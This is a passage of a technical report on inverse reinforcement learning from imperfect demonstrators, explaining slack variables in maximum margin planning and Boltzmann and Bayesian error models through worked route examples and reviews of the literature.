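# Slack variables and Boltzmann noise models for learning rewards from suboptimal demonstrators

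## Why does learning a reward from imperfect behaviour need a model of error?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with recorded behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. This is useful because few people could write down everything a good driver cares about, but recordings of good drivers are easy to get. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes uses that include teaching a helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's flights and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

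The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour the reward is learned from. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. People miss turnings, give in to temptation and differ in skill. A program that learns from them needs a rule for separating what they wanted from their errors, and it can't learn that rule from their behaviour alone.

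### The parts of the problem

Most IRL work describes the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, and a trajectory is one run of states and actions. The value of a policy, from a given starting state, is the discounted reward it collects on average:

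V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An action is optimal if it has the highest Q-value in its state.

Many methods also assume that the reward is linear in features. A feature φ is a measurable property of a state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), so that learning the reward means learning the weights w. In their work on taxi routes, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 22 features, covering the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. Adding up the discounted features along the way gives a policy's expected feature counts:

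μ(π) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

It follows that V(π) = w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

Regret measures how far behaviour falls short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy in question:

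Reg(π, R) = max V(π′) − V(π) = max w·(μ(π′) − μ(π))

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the same quantity under the name "suboptimality gap". It is zero exactly when the policy is optimal. Where chance plays no part in the environment, the formula also applies to a single trajectory with its own feature counts. Regret always depends on a reward, though. The same drive to work can have no regret for someone who likes scenery and a lot for someone who is late, so nobody can read a demonstrator's regret off the data without first knowing, or guessing, the reward.

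IRL is the problem of finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given every other part of the MDP. The difficulty is deciding what "best explains" should mean.

### The reward that explains everything

Any demonstration is optimal under a reward whose weights are all zero, because every policy then has value zero and none has any regret. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, and Ziebart and colleagues both point this out. Optimality alone is therefore not enough to show that a reward explains behaviour.

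Ng and Russell's exact condition for optimality shows how wide the gap is. Take the case where reward depends only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The value of each state satisfies V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal when no switch to another action leads to better states on average, that is, when P₁V is at least PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives

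(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R = 0 satisfies this condition, as does any other constant reward, because every state then has the same value and it makes no difference where an action leads. If a useful reward satisfies the condition, so does every positive multiple of it.

Excluding the all-zero reward does not help much. Kim and colleagues do this by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, but a reward that is equal for every state and action still fits every demonstrator. More data would not solve the problem either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed for the same reason.

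Ng and Russell considered all the rewards that make the observed policy optimal and chose one that separates that policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. This is sensible as long as at least one reward both makes the demonstrations optimal and distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

### What happens when demonstrations conflict

If a learner requires every demonstration to be optimal, an imperfect demonstrator can rule out every reward except zero. Suppose someone walks to the shop by a ten-minute path on Monday and a twenty-minute path on Tuesday, and the reward's only feature is walking time, with weight w. If both walks are optimal, they must have equal value. With no discounting, that means 10w = 20w, so w must be 0, and the learner finds out nothing about how much this person minds walking.

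The same thing happens with more features, but it takes more conflicting demonstrations. Whenever two demonstrations τ₁ and τ₂ start from the same place, strict optimality requires w·(μ(τ₁) − μ(τ₂)) = 0. Each independent conflict removes one dimension from the space of possible weights, and enough of them leave only rewards that value all behaviour equally. Small problems need only a few conflicts. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an example with two states and two actions, and so four deterministic policies, in which any reward that values three of the policies equally must value the fourth the same. If three demonstrators each followed a different policy, a learner that assumes strict optimality would have no basis for preferring any of the four.

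The same work proves that every policy is optimal under some reward, so a method that assumes strict optimality can find a reward even for a demonstrator who makes mistakes, and nothing visibly goes wrong. The proof constructs a reward that favours the actions the policy sometimes takes over those it never takes, which makes every policy that uses only those actions optimal. This reward doesn't depend on how often the demonstrator made each choice, which is most of the evidence. A driver who takes the good road nine times and the bad road once is therefore judged indifferent between them, just like a driver who splits the trips evenly.

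A learner could instead require each demonstration to earn more reward than every alternative. No reward can satisfy this requirement when two demonstrations conflict, because each would have to earn more than the other. Ziebart and colleagues say that, "quite frequently", no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

### Four reasons why behaviour looks suboptimal

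If a method must allow for suboptimal demonstrations, the reason they are suboptimal matters. At least four causes produce the same kind of record but need different corrections.

Random slips, such as a driver missing an exit or a hand shaking while guiding a robot arm, are the mildest kind of error. If slips are independent and favour no particular mistake, the demonstrator still takes the better option more often than the worse one, and more data makes the preference clearer.

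Systematic bias does not average out in this way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. One bias the paper covers is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away shrinks by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). With this factor, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the $100. A month ahead, the same two rewards count as 100/31, about 3.2, and 110/32, about 3.4, so the person prefers to wait. When the day arrives, the preference flips. In another example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a donut shop and stops there instead. Her path is a poor one for either goal, since an identical donut shop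 was closer to where she began. Hyperbolic discounting explains her path, provided that she fails to foresee her change of mind. A person's false beliefs can also mislead an observer. Someone who walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed may well want noodles.

Skill can vary within a group of demonstrators. Kim and colleagues give the examples of robot operators with unequal proficiency and people who rate the outputs of language models. Their demonstrators can also be equally good overall but specialise in different tasks, so that they can't be ranked from best to worst. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that a method that treats demonstrations from such a group as the work of one expert learns an average of everyone's behaviour. They also distinguish unskilled demonstrators who have the wrong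 idea of what is worth doing from those who have the right idea but carry it out erratically.

Finally, the demonstrator may not have made a mistake. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because cups should travel close to the table. The robot's features do not include distance from the table, so no setting of its weights accounts for the pushes, and a sensible correction looks erratic. The planner can cause the same problem. Ziebart and colleagues note that a planning algorithm that captures only part of the relevant state space cannot perfectly describe the observed behaviour. In these cases the demonstrator's regret is zero under the true reward but positive under every informative reward the learner can consider.

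It is hard to tell these causes apart using only the recorded behaviour. Bobu and colleagues designed their method to detect missing features, but they acknowledge it can still mistake a missing feature for slight noise when a candidate reward happens to fit the human input fairly well. They expect this to happen more often as the set of candidate rewards grows richer, and they think only much more human input would solve it.

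### Why the data cannot choose the model

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner cannot infer both a person's reward and their pattern of error from behaviour without assuming something about at least one of them. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner that turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one. Let R₁ be the reward that pays 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A perfectly rational planner that greedily maximises R₁ produces the observed policy. So does a perfectly self-defeating planner that minimises the negative of R₁. A planner that ignores rewards can also produce it when paired with a reward of zero, which would mean the person wants nothing.

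This ambiguity is worse than the one created by the all-zero reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing an optimal agent across enough different environments determines its reward up to scale and offset, which do not affect what is optimal. If the agent's rationality is unknown, however, observing it in more environments may not narrow the reward at all. Preferring simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity either, because these degenerate pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. The learner therefore needs an assumption about the planner that does not come from the data.

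The theorem concerns a learner that assumes nothing about how people err, but every working method assumes something. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumed link between reward and behaviour a behavioural model, and argue that in practice it will always be somewhat wrong. How much this matters depends on the purpose. They observe that a false reward can still be good enough if the aim is only to copy a skill, but not if the aim is to find out what a person wants. Even the method of Kim and colleagues, which they call model-free because it uses no probabilities, requires an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret, which is a weaker assumption about error than a full account of how people choose.

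### Three routes and two answers

In a simple example, a driver can get to work by the motorway, the main road or the back lane, which are worth 10, 9 and 5 to them. Each trip involves only one decision, so a route's reward, value and Q-value are the same number. The learner observes which routes the driver takes but does not know these rewards.

Slack variables allow a demonstration to score lower than the best alternative but penalize the shortfall, and the learner looks for a reward that keeps these penalties small. Boltzmann models give every option some probability, with lower-value options less likely, so the learner can look for a reward that makes the observed choices likely.

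In this report, the inverse temperature β is how reliable a Boltzmann model assumes the demonstrator to be, from zero for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. The penalty weight C sets the importance of reducing slack relative to keeping the reward weights small, and ζ is the slack. The original papers use different notation. Ratliff and colleagues write γ for the penalty weight and use β to adjust for the length of an example, Ziebart and colleagues write ζ for a path, and Evans and colleagues call the inverse temperature α.

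## How do slack variables treat a demonstration that is not the best?

Maximum margin planning (MMP), which Ratliff and colleagues published in 2006, teaches outdoor robots to choose routes. A person draws example routes on a map, and the method searches for a reward under which an ordinary route planner would choose the same routes. Slack variables let MMP use examples that are not the best routes under that reward.

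### The margin

MMP starts from a requirement that is stricter than optimality. A demonstration has to earn more than every alternative, and the lead it needs, called the margin, is larger for alternatives that differ more from it. For a demonstration τᵢ and any alternative policy π, the requirement is

w·μ(τᵢ) ≥ w·μ(π) + mᵢ(π)

where mᵢ(π) is the margin. Each demonstration can come with its own map, start and destination, but the weights w are the same for all of them. This is what allows the learned reward to work on a new map.

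The margin is a sum of losses ℓᵢ(s, a) on individual states and actions, and it is zero for the demonstration itself. A simple choice is to count the map squares that a path visits and the demonstrator did not. A path with three such squares then has to score at least 3 worse than the demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed count, which is lower for paths near the demonstration. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell typically use a loss that rises gradually from 0 on the demonstrated path to 1 far away from it. They recommend this when the demonstrations are noisy, because a path that is almost right then has to score only slightly worse than the demonstration.

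A map contains far too many paths to check one at a time. But if the demonstration meets the requirement against the alternative with the highest total of reward and margin, it meets it against all the others too. One condition per demonstration is therefore enough:

w·μ(τᵢ) ≥ max [w·μ(π) + mᵢ(π)]

where the maximum runs over all policies π. The policy that reaches this maximum is the demonstration's strongest rival. Finding it is an ordinary planning problem, since the learner can add the charges ℓᵢ(s, a) to the current reward and run the usual planner. In effect, the planner earns a bonus for straying from the demonstration, and the demonstration has to win anyway.

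The margin would mean very little if the weights could be any size, because multiplying every weight by a million turns a lead of 0.001 into a lead of 1,000. *Learning from Failures* (2025) likewise notes that a constant margin of 1 is arbitrary because anyone can rescale it along with the weights. MMP therefore looks for the smallest weights that meet the margins.

### Adding slack

Often no weights meet every margin, and small ones are even less likely to. MMP gives each demonstration a slack variable ζᵢ, which makes up the difference, and solves

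minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ bᵢ ζᵢ^q

subject to w·μ(τᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max [w·μ(π) + mᵢ(π)] for every demonstration i.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, n is the number of demonstrations, and C is the penalty weight. The number bᵢ sets how much demonstration i counts, and q is 1 for linear slack or 2 for squared slack.

Because slack costs something, the solution never contains more of it than it needs. Each slack variable ends up exactly equal to the amount by which its demonstration misses the requirement:

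ζᵢ = max [w·μ(π) + mᵢ(π)] − w·μ(τᵢ)

The slack can't be negative if the demonstration is one of the policies in the maximum, because the demonstration has a margin of zero. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) describes a case where it isn't one of them. A delivery driver goes back to a customer with a missing package, but the learner's model allows only one visit to each customer. The formula can then give a negative number, and one remedy the paper suggests is to treat negative values as zero.

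The maximum in the constraint is awkward for standard solvers. Ratliff and colleagues replace it with a value v(s) for each state and require

v(s) ≥ w·φ(s, a) + ℓᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

The smallest v(s₀) that satisfies these inequalities is the score of the strongest rival path from the starting state s₀, so the constraint becomes w·μ(τᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ v(s₀). Every constraint is now linear and the objective is quadratic, so the problem is a quadratic program. Its size depends on the number of states and actions instead of the number of paths. A map of 100 by 100 squares with eight moves from each square needs about 80,000 constraints per demonstration.

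### Slack on the three routes

The driver's real rewards for the motorway, the main road and the back lanes are 10, 9 and 5. If the margin is zero, slack equals regret, so the three routes have slacks of 0, 1 and 5. Researchers in inverse optimisation, who infer objectives from observed decisions of any kind, call this quantity the suboptimality loss. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) uses it as a training loss, which is zero only when the observed decision is optimal.

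Now suppose the demonstrated route has to beat each of the others by 1. A trip by the back lanes has to reach 11, which is the motorway's 10 plus the margin of 1, so its slack is 11 − 5 = 6. The slack of a main-road trip is 11 − 9 = 2. The slack of a motorway trip is 0, because the motorway already leads the main road by 1.

The margin can also differ between pairs of routes, with a larger margin for routes that look less alike. If the margin between the back lanes and each of the other two routes is 3, a trip by the back lanes has slack of 10 + 3 − 5 = 8, although its regret is still only 5. In general, slack is at least the demonstration's regret plus the margin between the demonstration and the best route under the current reward.

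The margin is still important, because without one no reward can beat the all-zero reward, which has no slack and the smallest possible weights. *Maximum Optimality Margin* (2023) describes this as a common problem for methods that minimise the suboptimality loss directly, and uses a margin to keep the weights from shrinking to zero. The table shows what happens to slack when the learner multiplies all three rewards by the same number.

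| Rewards (motorway, main road, back lanes) | Slack with no margin | Slack with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 0, 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 |
| 10, 9, 5 | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 20, 18, 10 | 0, 2, 10 | 0, 3, 11 |

With a margin, making the rewards larger reduces the slack on a motorway trip, at least until the motorway leads by 1, but increases it on trips by the other two routes. Without a margin, making the rewards larger does not reduce the slack on any trip.

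Some later formulations count slack differently. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version with a margin of 1 and a separate slack variable for every action the demonstrator could have taken but did not. A trip by the back lanes then has a slack of 6 relative to the motorway and 5 relative to the main road, for a total of 11. The total is still 2 for the main road and 0 for the motorway. Whereas MMP counts only the strongest alternative, this version adds up the slack across alternatives, so a mistake with the same shortfall gets a larger total when there are more good options.

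### How the learner is trained

Since slack equals the shortfall, the learner can put the formula for ζᵢ straight into the objective and drop the constraints. Dividing by C as well gives

R(w) = (1/n) Σ bᵢ (max [w·μ(π) + mᵢ(π)] − w·μ(τᵢ))^q + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/C.

With q = 1, each term in the sum is a hinge loss, which is zero when the demonstration meets its margin and otherwise rises in proportion to the shortfall.

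This is a stand-in for the robot designer's real goal, which is for the planner's route to match the demonstrated one. The mismatch itself is hard to minimise because small changes in the weights usually leave the planned route unchanged, then at some point abruptly switch it to another. Slack changes smoothly enough to guide the search, and it is never smaller than the mismatch as measured by the margin. If the learner reduces slack to 0.5, the planned route can differ from the demonstration by at most 0.5 by that measure. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (2026) describes this hinge loss as a common substitute in problems whose output is a whole structure, such as a path.

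The objective is convex, so the learner can't get stuck in a solution that is only the best among its neighbours. It does have corners, where the strongest rival changes from one policy to another and the gradient does not exist. Ratliff and colleagues use a subgradient, which is a slope that still works at a corner. For linear slack it is

g = λw + (1/n) Σ bᵢ (μ(πᵢ*) − μ(τᵢ))

where πᵢ* is the strongest rival of demonstration i. Apart from the term that shrinks the weights, this is a difference of feature counts. If the rival crosses eight squares of grass and the demonstrator crossed two, the reward for grass goes down in proportion to the difference of six. Squared slack multiplies each demonstration's difference by 2ζᵢ.

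Training repeats these steps:

1. For each demonstration, add the charges ℓᵢ(s, a) to the current reward and run the planner to find the strongest rival.
2. Subtract the demonstration's feature counts from the rival's, and combine the results into g.
3. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.
4. If the planner only works with positive costs, as the A* search algorithm does, move the weights back to the nearest values that keep every cost positive.

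The learner does not have to write out the large quadratic program, and it can use whatever fast planner the robot already has. Ratliff and colleagues prove that, with a small constant step size, the weights quickly approach a region around the best solution but may not reach the solution itself. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the steps, the weights converge to the best solution, but more slowly.

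A demonstration that beats every alternative by more than its margin has no effect on g, because it is then its own strongest rival and the feature counts cancel. Under rewards of 20, 18 and 10, for example, the motorway leads by 2 and needs a lead of only 1. Adding a hundred more motorway trips would not change the weights, if C grows with n so that the penalty per trip stays the same. However, removing a demonstration that sits exactly on its margin might change them.

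By contrast, a demonstration that no reward can make optimal never stops pulling on the learned reward. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell give the example of a person who steers unnecessarily wide of an obstacle on open grass. Suppose the person's path crosses twelve squares of grass and the shortest path crosses ten. Leaving the margin aside, the learner can reduce the shortfall only by lowering the penalty for crossing grass, and the pull to lower it is just as strong however low it already is. In their illustration, this stopped the planner from reproducing a second, reasonable path. They say small cases of this are common because people often draw routes a few percent longer than necessary.

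One fix is to rescale the two sets of feature counts to the same length before subtracting them in the update, so that two paths that differ only in how much grass they cross cancel out. Another is to compare alternatives with the best path in a corridor around the demonstration. Both are additions to MMP, which suggests that its developers found slack alone did not protect enough against ordinary human sloppiness.

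### What the settings do

The choice of margin affects how well the learned weights work on new examples. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, compared three versions on optical character recognition of whole words, training each on 600 examples and testing it on 5,500. The version whose margin grew with the number of wrong letters generalised noticeably better than the other two. The version with no margin soon began to overfit, and the one with a fixed margin of 1 came in between. This supports a graded margin, but the experiment did not involve flawed demonstrators. A designer can also use the margin to add knowledge, by making it much larger for paths through places where a robot should never go.

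The weights bᵢ correct for path length. A long path can fall short at more steps, so without a correction it would tend to dominate the fit. In their 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues set bᵢ to 1 divided by the path's length to the power q, so the learner penalises the shortfall per step. They used squared slack (q = 2), so a shortfall of 10 over 20 steps was penalised 25 times as heavily as the same shortfall over 100 steps.

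Squaring also changes which demonstrations have the most influence. With a margin of 1 and equal bᵢ, a main-road trip and a back-lanes trip have slacks of 2 and 6. Their penalties are 2 and 6 with linear slack, and 4 and 36 with squared slack. In the subgradient, linear slack gives both trips the same multiplier, while squared slack gives the back-lanes trip three times the multiplier of the main-road trip. If the worst demonstrations are blunders, squared slack gives them the most influence. Linear slack limits the influence of any one trip, so it is safer when a few demonstrations are very bad.

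The 2006 experiments show that MMP can learn different preferences from very little data, but they didn't vary the quality of the demonstrations, so they don't settle how well any of this works with poor demonstrators. In one experiment, a planner trained on a single example path along a road followed roads in a different part of the map, and one trained on a single path through woodland kept to the trees. In another, which used laser scans taken from a helicopter, MMP produced better routes than a classifier that predicted the next move, even though the classifier typically got between 70% and 85% of individual moves right.

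### Why C is not a noise level

A high C does not mean that the demonstrator is reliable, nor a low C that they are careless, as a single mistaken trip shows.

Suppose the driver cares about two features of a route, the minutes it saves and its scenery, and values each minute saved and each point of scenery at 1.

| Route | Minutes saved | Scenery | Real reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
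| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Main road | 7 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Back lanes | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

One morning the driver misses the turning for the motorway and takes the main road. The learner is trained on only this trip, with a margin of 1 for both alternatives. Under the real reward, the trip would have slack of 2, but the learner isn't given that reward and can avoid slack by choosing a different one. The smallest weights that meet both margins are 1 for a minute and 2 for a point of scenery. These weights make the main road worth 11 and the other two routes 10 each, so the slack is zero and the missed turning is treated as a strong preference for scenery.

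With linear slack and b = 1, this is the solution for any C of 5 or more. Below 5, the weights are C/5 and 2C/5, and the slack is 1 − C/5. At C = 2.5, the routes are worth 5, 5.5 and 5, and the slack is 0.5. The main road ranks first at every positive value of C. Lowering C shrinks all the rewards without changing their order, whereas lowering a measure of reliability would make the learner treat the trip as a likely mistake. Squared slack gives the same order, but some slack always remains because the penalty for the last bit of it is almost zero.

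The value of C at which slack disappears also depends on the units of the features. If someone records scenery on a scale ten times finer, so that the routes score 0, 20 and 50, the weights become 1 and 0.2 and the routes are still worth 10, 11 and 10. But slack disappears at C = 1.04 instead of 5, even though nothing about the driver has changed. *Learning to Search* mentions a related weakness of the original linear method, which is that features with a large range tend to dominate the learned reward.

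When demonstrations conflict, C can affect which of them the learner satisfies, so it is not always just a matter of scale. C still can't be used to predict how often a driver will take the second-best route. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that their own method includes MMP as a special case, and they describe the equivalent setting as a trade-off between total slack and the penalty on the weights. They recommend choosing it by how well the learned model performs on held-out data, for example by cross-validation. The best value therefore depends on the amount of data and the choice of features as well as on the demonstrator's errors. This fits the original purpose of MMP, which Ratliff and colleagues designed to copy behaviour. They describe the method as agnostic about whether the demonstrator has a real reward at all.

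*Principles of Robot Autonomy* makes a stronger claim for slack. The textbook compares MMP with apprenticeship learning, a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng that looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible lead. If the expert is imperfect, the widest lead may be zero, and the weights may all be zero too. According to the textbook, slack lets MMP find an informative reward even then. The textbook argues this from the equations and gives no experiment. The margin does penalize the all-zero reward, since each demonstration then has slack equal to its largest margin. But that penalty is limited, and if the demonstrations conflict enough, the all-zero reward may still minimize the objective, which is close to the situation that Ziebart and colleagues object to. A reward far from zero can also mislead, as when the one learned from the missed turning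 ranks the main road above the motorway.

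## How do Boltzmann and Bayesian models give worse actions a probability?

In a Boltzmann model whose options have values Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the probability of option i is

P(i) = exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ)

The sum in the denominator, called the normaliser, runs over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule comes from mathematical psychology and econometrics. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Luce's axiom of choice, under which people choose options in proportion to their desirability, and to the assumption that desirability grows exponentially with reward.

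The driver's three routes are worth 10, 9 and 5, and these values affect the probabilities only through their differences. At β = 1, the weights relative to the best route are 1, e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻⁵ = 0.007. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.375, gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005.

| β | Motorway | Main road | Back lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.242 |
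| 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.359 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

The odds between two routes are exp(β × gap), whatever other routes exist. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change these odds, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Unlike the penalty weight C in MMP, β determines how likely the driver is to take a worse route, given the rewards. The main road's probability peaks at 0.38 when β is about 0.28. If the rewards are known, a main-road trip therefore suggests that the driver is neither very reliable nor completely random.

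### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this rule to a demonstrator who makes a series of decisions. They make two assumptions. The demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, and so is not, for example, taking random actions to explore. The demonstrator's policy is also stationary, which means that it doesn't change over time or in response to earlier events. Given the reward, each observed action is then independent of the others, and the probabilities multiply:

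P(O | R) = Π exp(βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Zᵢ(R), with Zᵢ(R) = Σₐ exp(βQ*(sᵢ, a; R))

Here O is the list of observed states and actions, and Q* is the Q-value under reward R. The model allows for a mistake in the current action, but Q* is calculated as if no mistakes will follow.

Ramachandran and Amir write β as α with a subscript for the demonstrator, and describe it as the degree of confidence in that demonstrator's ability to choose well. Its value can differ between demonstrators, and Ramachandran and Amir treat it as known.

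Bayes' theorem combines this likelihood with a prior, P(R), which describes what the learner believes about the reward before seeing any behaviour:

P(R | O) = P(O | R) P(R) / P(O)

The result is the posterior, which gives a probability for every possible reward. In the example of the missed turning that misled MMP, a learner might consider only two rewards, with equal prior probability: the driver's real reward and the scenic reward that MMP learned, which values the routes at 10, 11 and 10. At β = 1, a single main-road trip has probability 0.27 under the real reward and 0.58 under the scenic one, so the probability of the real reward falls from 50% to 32%. At β = 0.1 it stays at about 50%, because such an erratic driver could easily have taken any of the roads. At β = 5 it falls to 0.7%. At β = 1, adding nine motorway trips to the record makes the real reward about 30,000 times as probable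 as the scenic one.

Here the all-zero reward gives each route a probability of one third, which makes those ten trips about 900 times less probable than the real reward does. The trips therefore favor the real reward without the margin that strict optimality needs to rule out the all-zero one.

The choice of prior depends on the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner that knows only the range of possible rewards. If most states matter little, they prefer a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero. For planning problems with a few goal states, they suggest a Beta prior, which favours the two ends of the range. They also tested an Ising prior, from the physics of magnets, on simulated adventure games. It links the rewards of neighbouring states, since whether a door is locked, for instance, makes no difference to the reward for picking up the treasure. This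 prior recovered rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

### The normaliser is not a constant

The 2007 paper takes a shortcut that its own model does not justify. After writing a separate normaliser Zᵢ for each action, Ramachandran and Amir merge them into a single number and give the posterior, in their equation 3, as

P(R | O) = (1/Z′) exp(β Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) P(R)

They say that Z′ is hard to compute but that their sampling method needs only the ratio of the posterior at two rewards, in which a constant cancels. P(O) does cancel, and so do the environment's transition probabilities, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) explains. But each Zᵢ is a sum over Q-values, which change with the reward, so the Zᵢ do not cancel.

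The rewards for the ten trips add up to 99 under the real reward and 101 under the scenic one. Without the normaliser, the scenic reward is therefore e², or about 7, times as probable as the real one, but with the normaliser the real one is 30,000 times as probable. Leaving out the normaliser removes the comparison with the other roads, so any reward that scores the observed actions highly is favoured. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward under equation 3 as written would give every state the highest allowed value, which would make every policy optimal.

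The paper's proof that the sampler converges quickly under a uniform prior (Theorem 4) has the same omission. It treats the normaliser as a constant, drops it, and analyses only the sum of Q-values. The theorem can probably be repaired, because it requires the rewards to be small, in proportion to 1 divided by the number of states, which limits how much the missing terms can vary.

It is unclear whether the mistake affected the experiments, since the paper's pseudocode takes the distribution as an input and would work with either version. Later work uses the full formula. Choi and Kim wrote out the denominator for every observed state in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), and so did Bajgar and colleagues.

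In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) studied how ignoring the normaliser affects reward learning in models that assign probabilities to whole trajectories. For linear rewards with a weight vector of length one, they prove that ignoring the normaliser is safe only if the feature counts of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, which is hard to arrange in practice. They also simulated robots learning to push a box, close a door and pour coffee. In each task, 100 simulated people each gave three Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, and the robots that ignored the normaliser learned the least accurate rewards.

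### What the Bayesian experiments found

Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated demonstrator. One used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, and they controlled its learning rate so that it came close to the best policy without reaching it. The other planned only k steps ahead, with k slightly below the length of the task. Bayesian IRL made substantially smaller errors than Ng and Russell's method in both the reward and the value of the learned policy.

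Neither demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. A half-trained Q-learner has wrong estimates of some values, so it can make the same mistake every time it reaches a state. A short-sighted planner always ignores rewards beyond its horizon. A Boltzmann demonstrator would choose at random on each visit, with worse actions less likely. The results suggest that the method can tolerate some mismatch between its error model and the real errors. But both demonstrators were nearly optimal, and the method it beat doesn't allow for errors, so the experiment can't show that the exponential form is right.

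Even when the demonstrator fits the model, a poor approximation of the posterior can make the learner far too confident. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five short demonstrations, generated at β = 2, in each of 100 random grids. Sampling from the true posterior produced 90% credible intervals that contained the real reward 89% of the time, so the stated uncertainty was about right. The paper's own faster approximation achieved 90%, but an earlier one, AVRIL, reached only 52%.

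These methods have been hard to use mainly because they are slow. A sampler may need to try thousands of rewards, and each one requires solving a planning problem to find Q*. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the work by keeping the current best policy and replanning only when a new reward made another policy better. Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 method instead proposes Q-values and calculates the reward they imply, R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)], which requires no planning.

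### Maximum entropy over whole paths

Ziebart and colleagues reached a Boltzmann model from a different starting point. Abbeel and Ng had proposed looking for behaviour with the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, and therefore the same value. But many probability distributions over paths have the right averages, and some give particular paths more probability for reasons unrelated to the features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours particular paths no more than matching the averages requires.

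For an environment without chance, this means solving

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) μ(τ) = μ̂ and Σ P(τ) = 1

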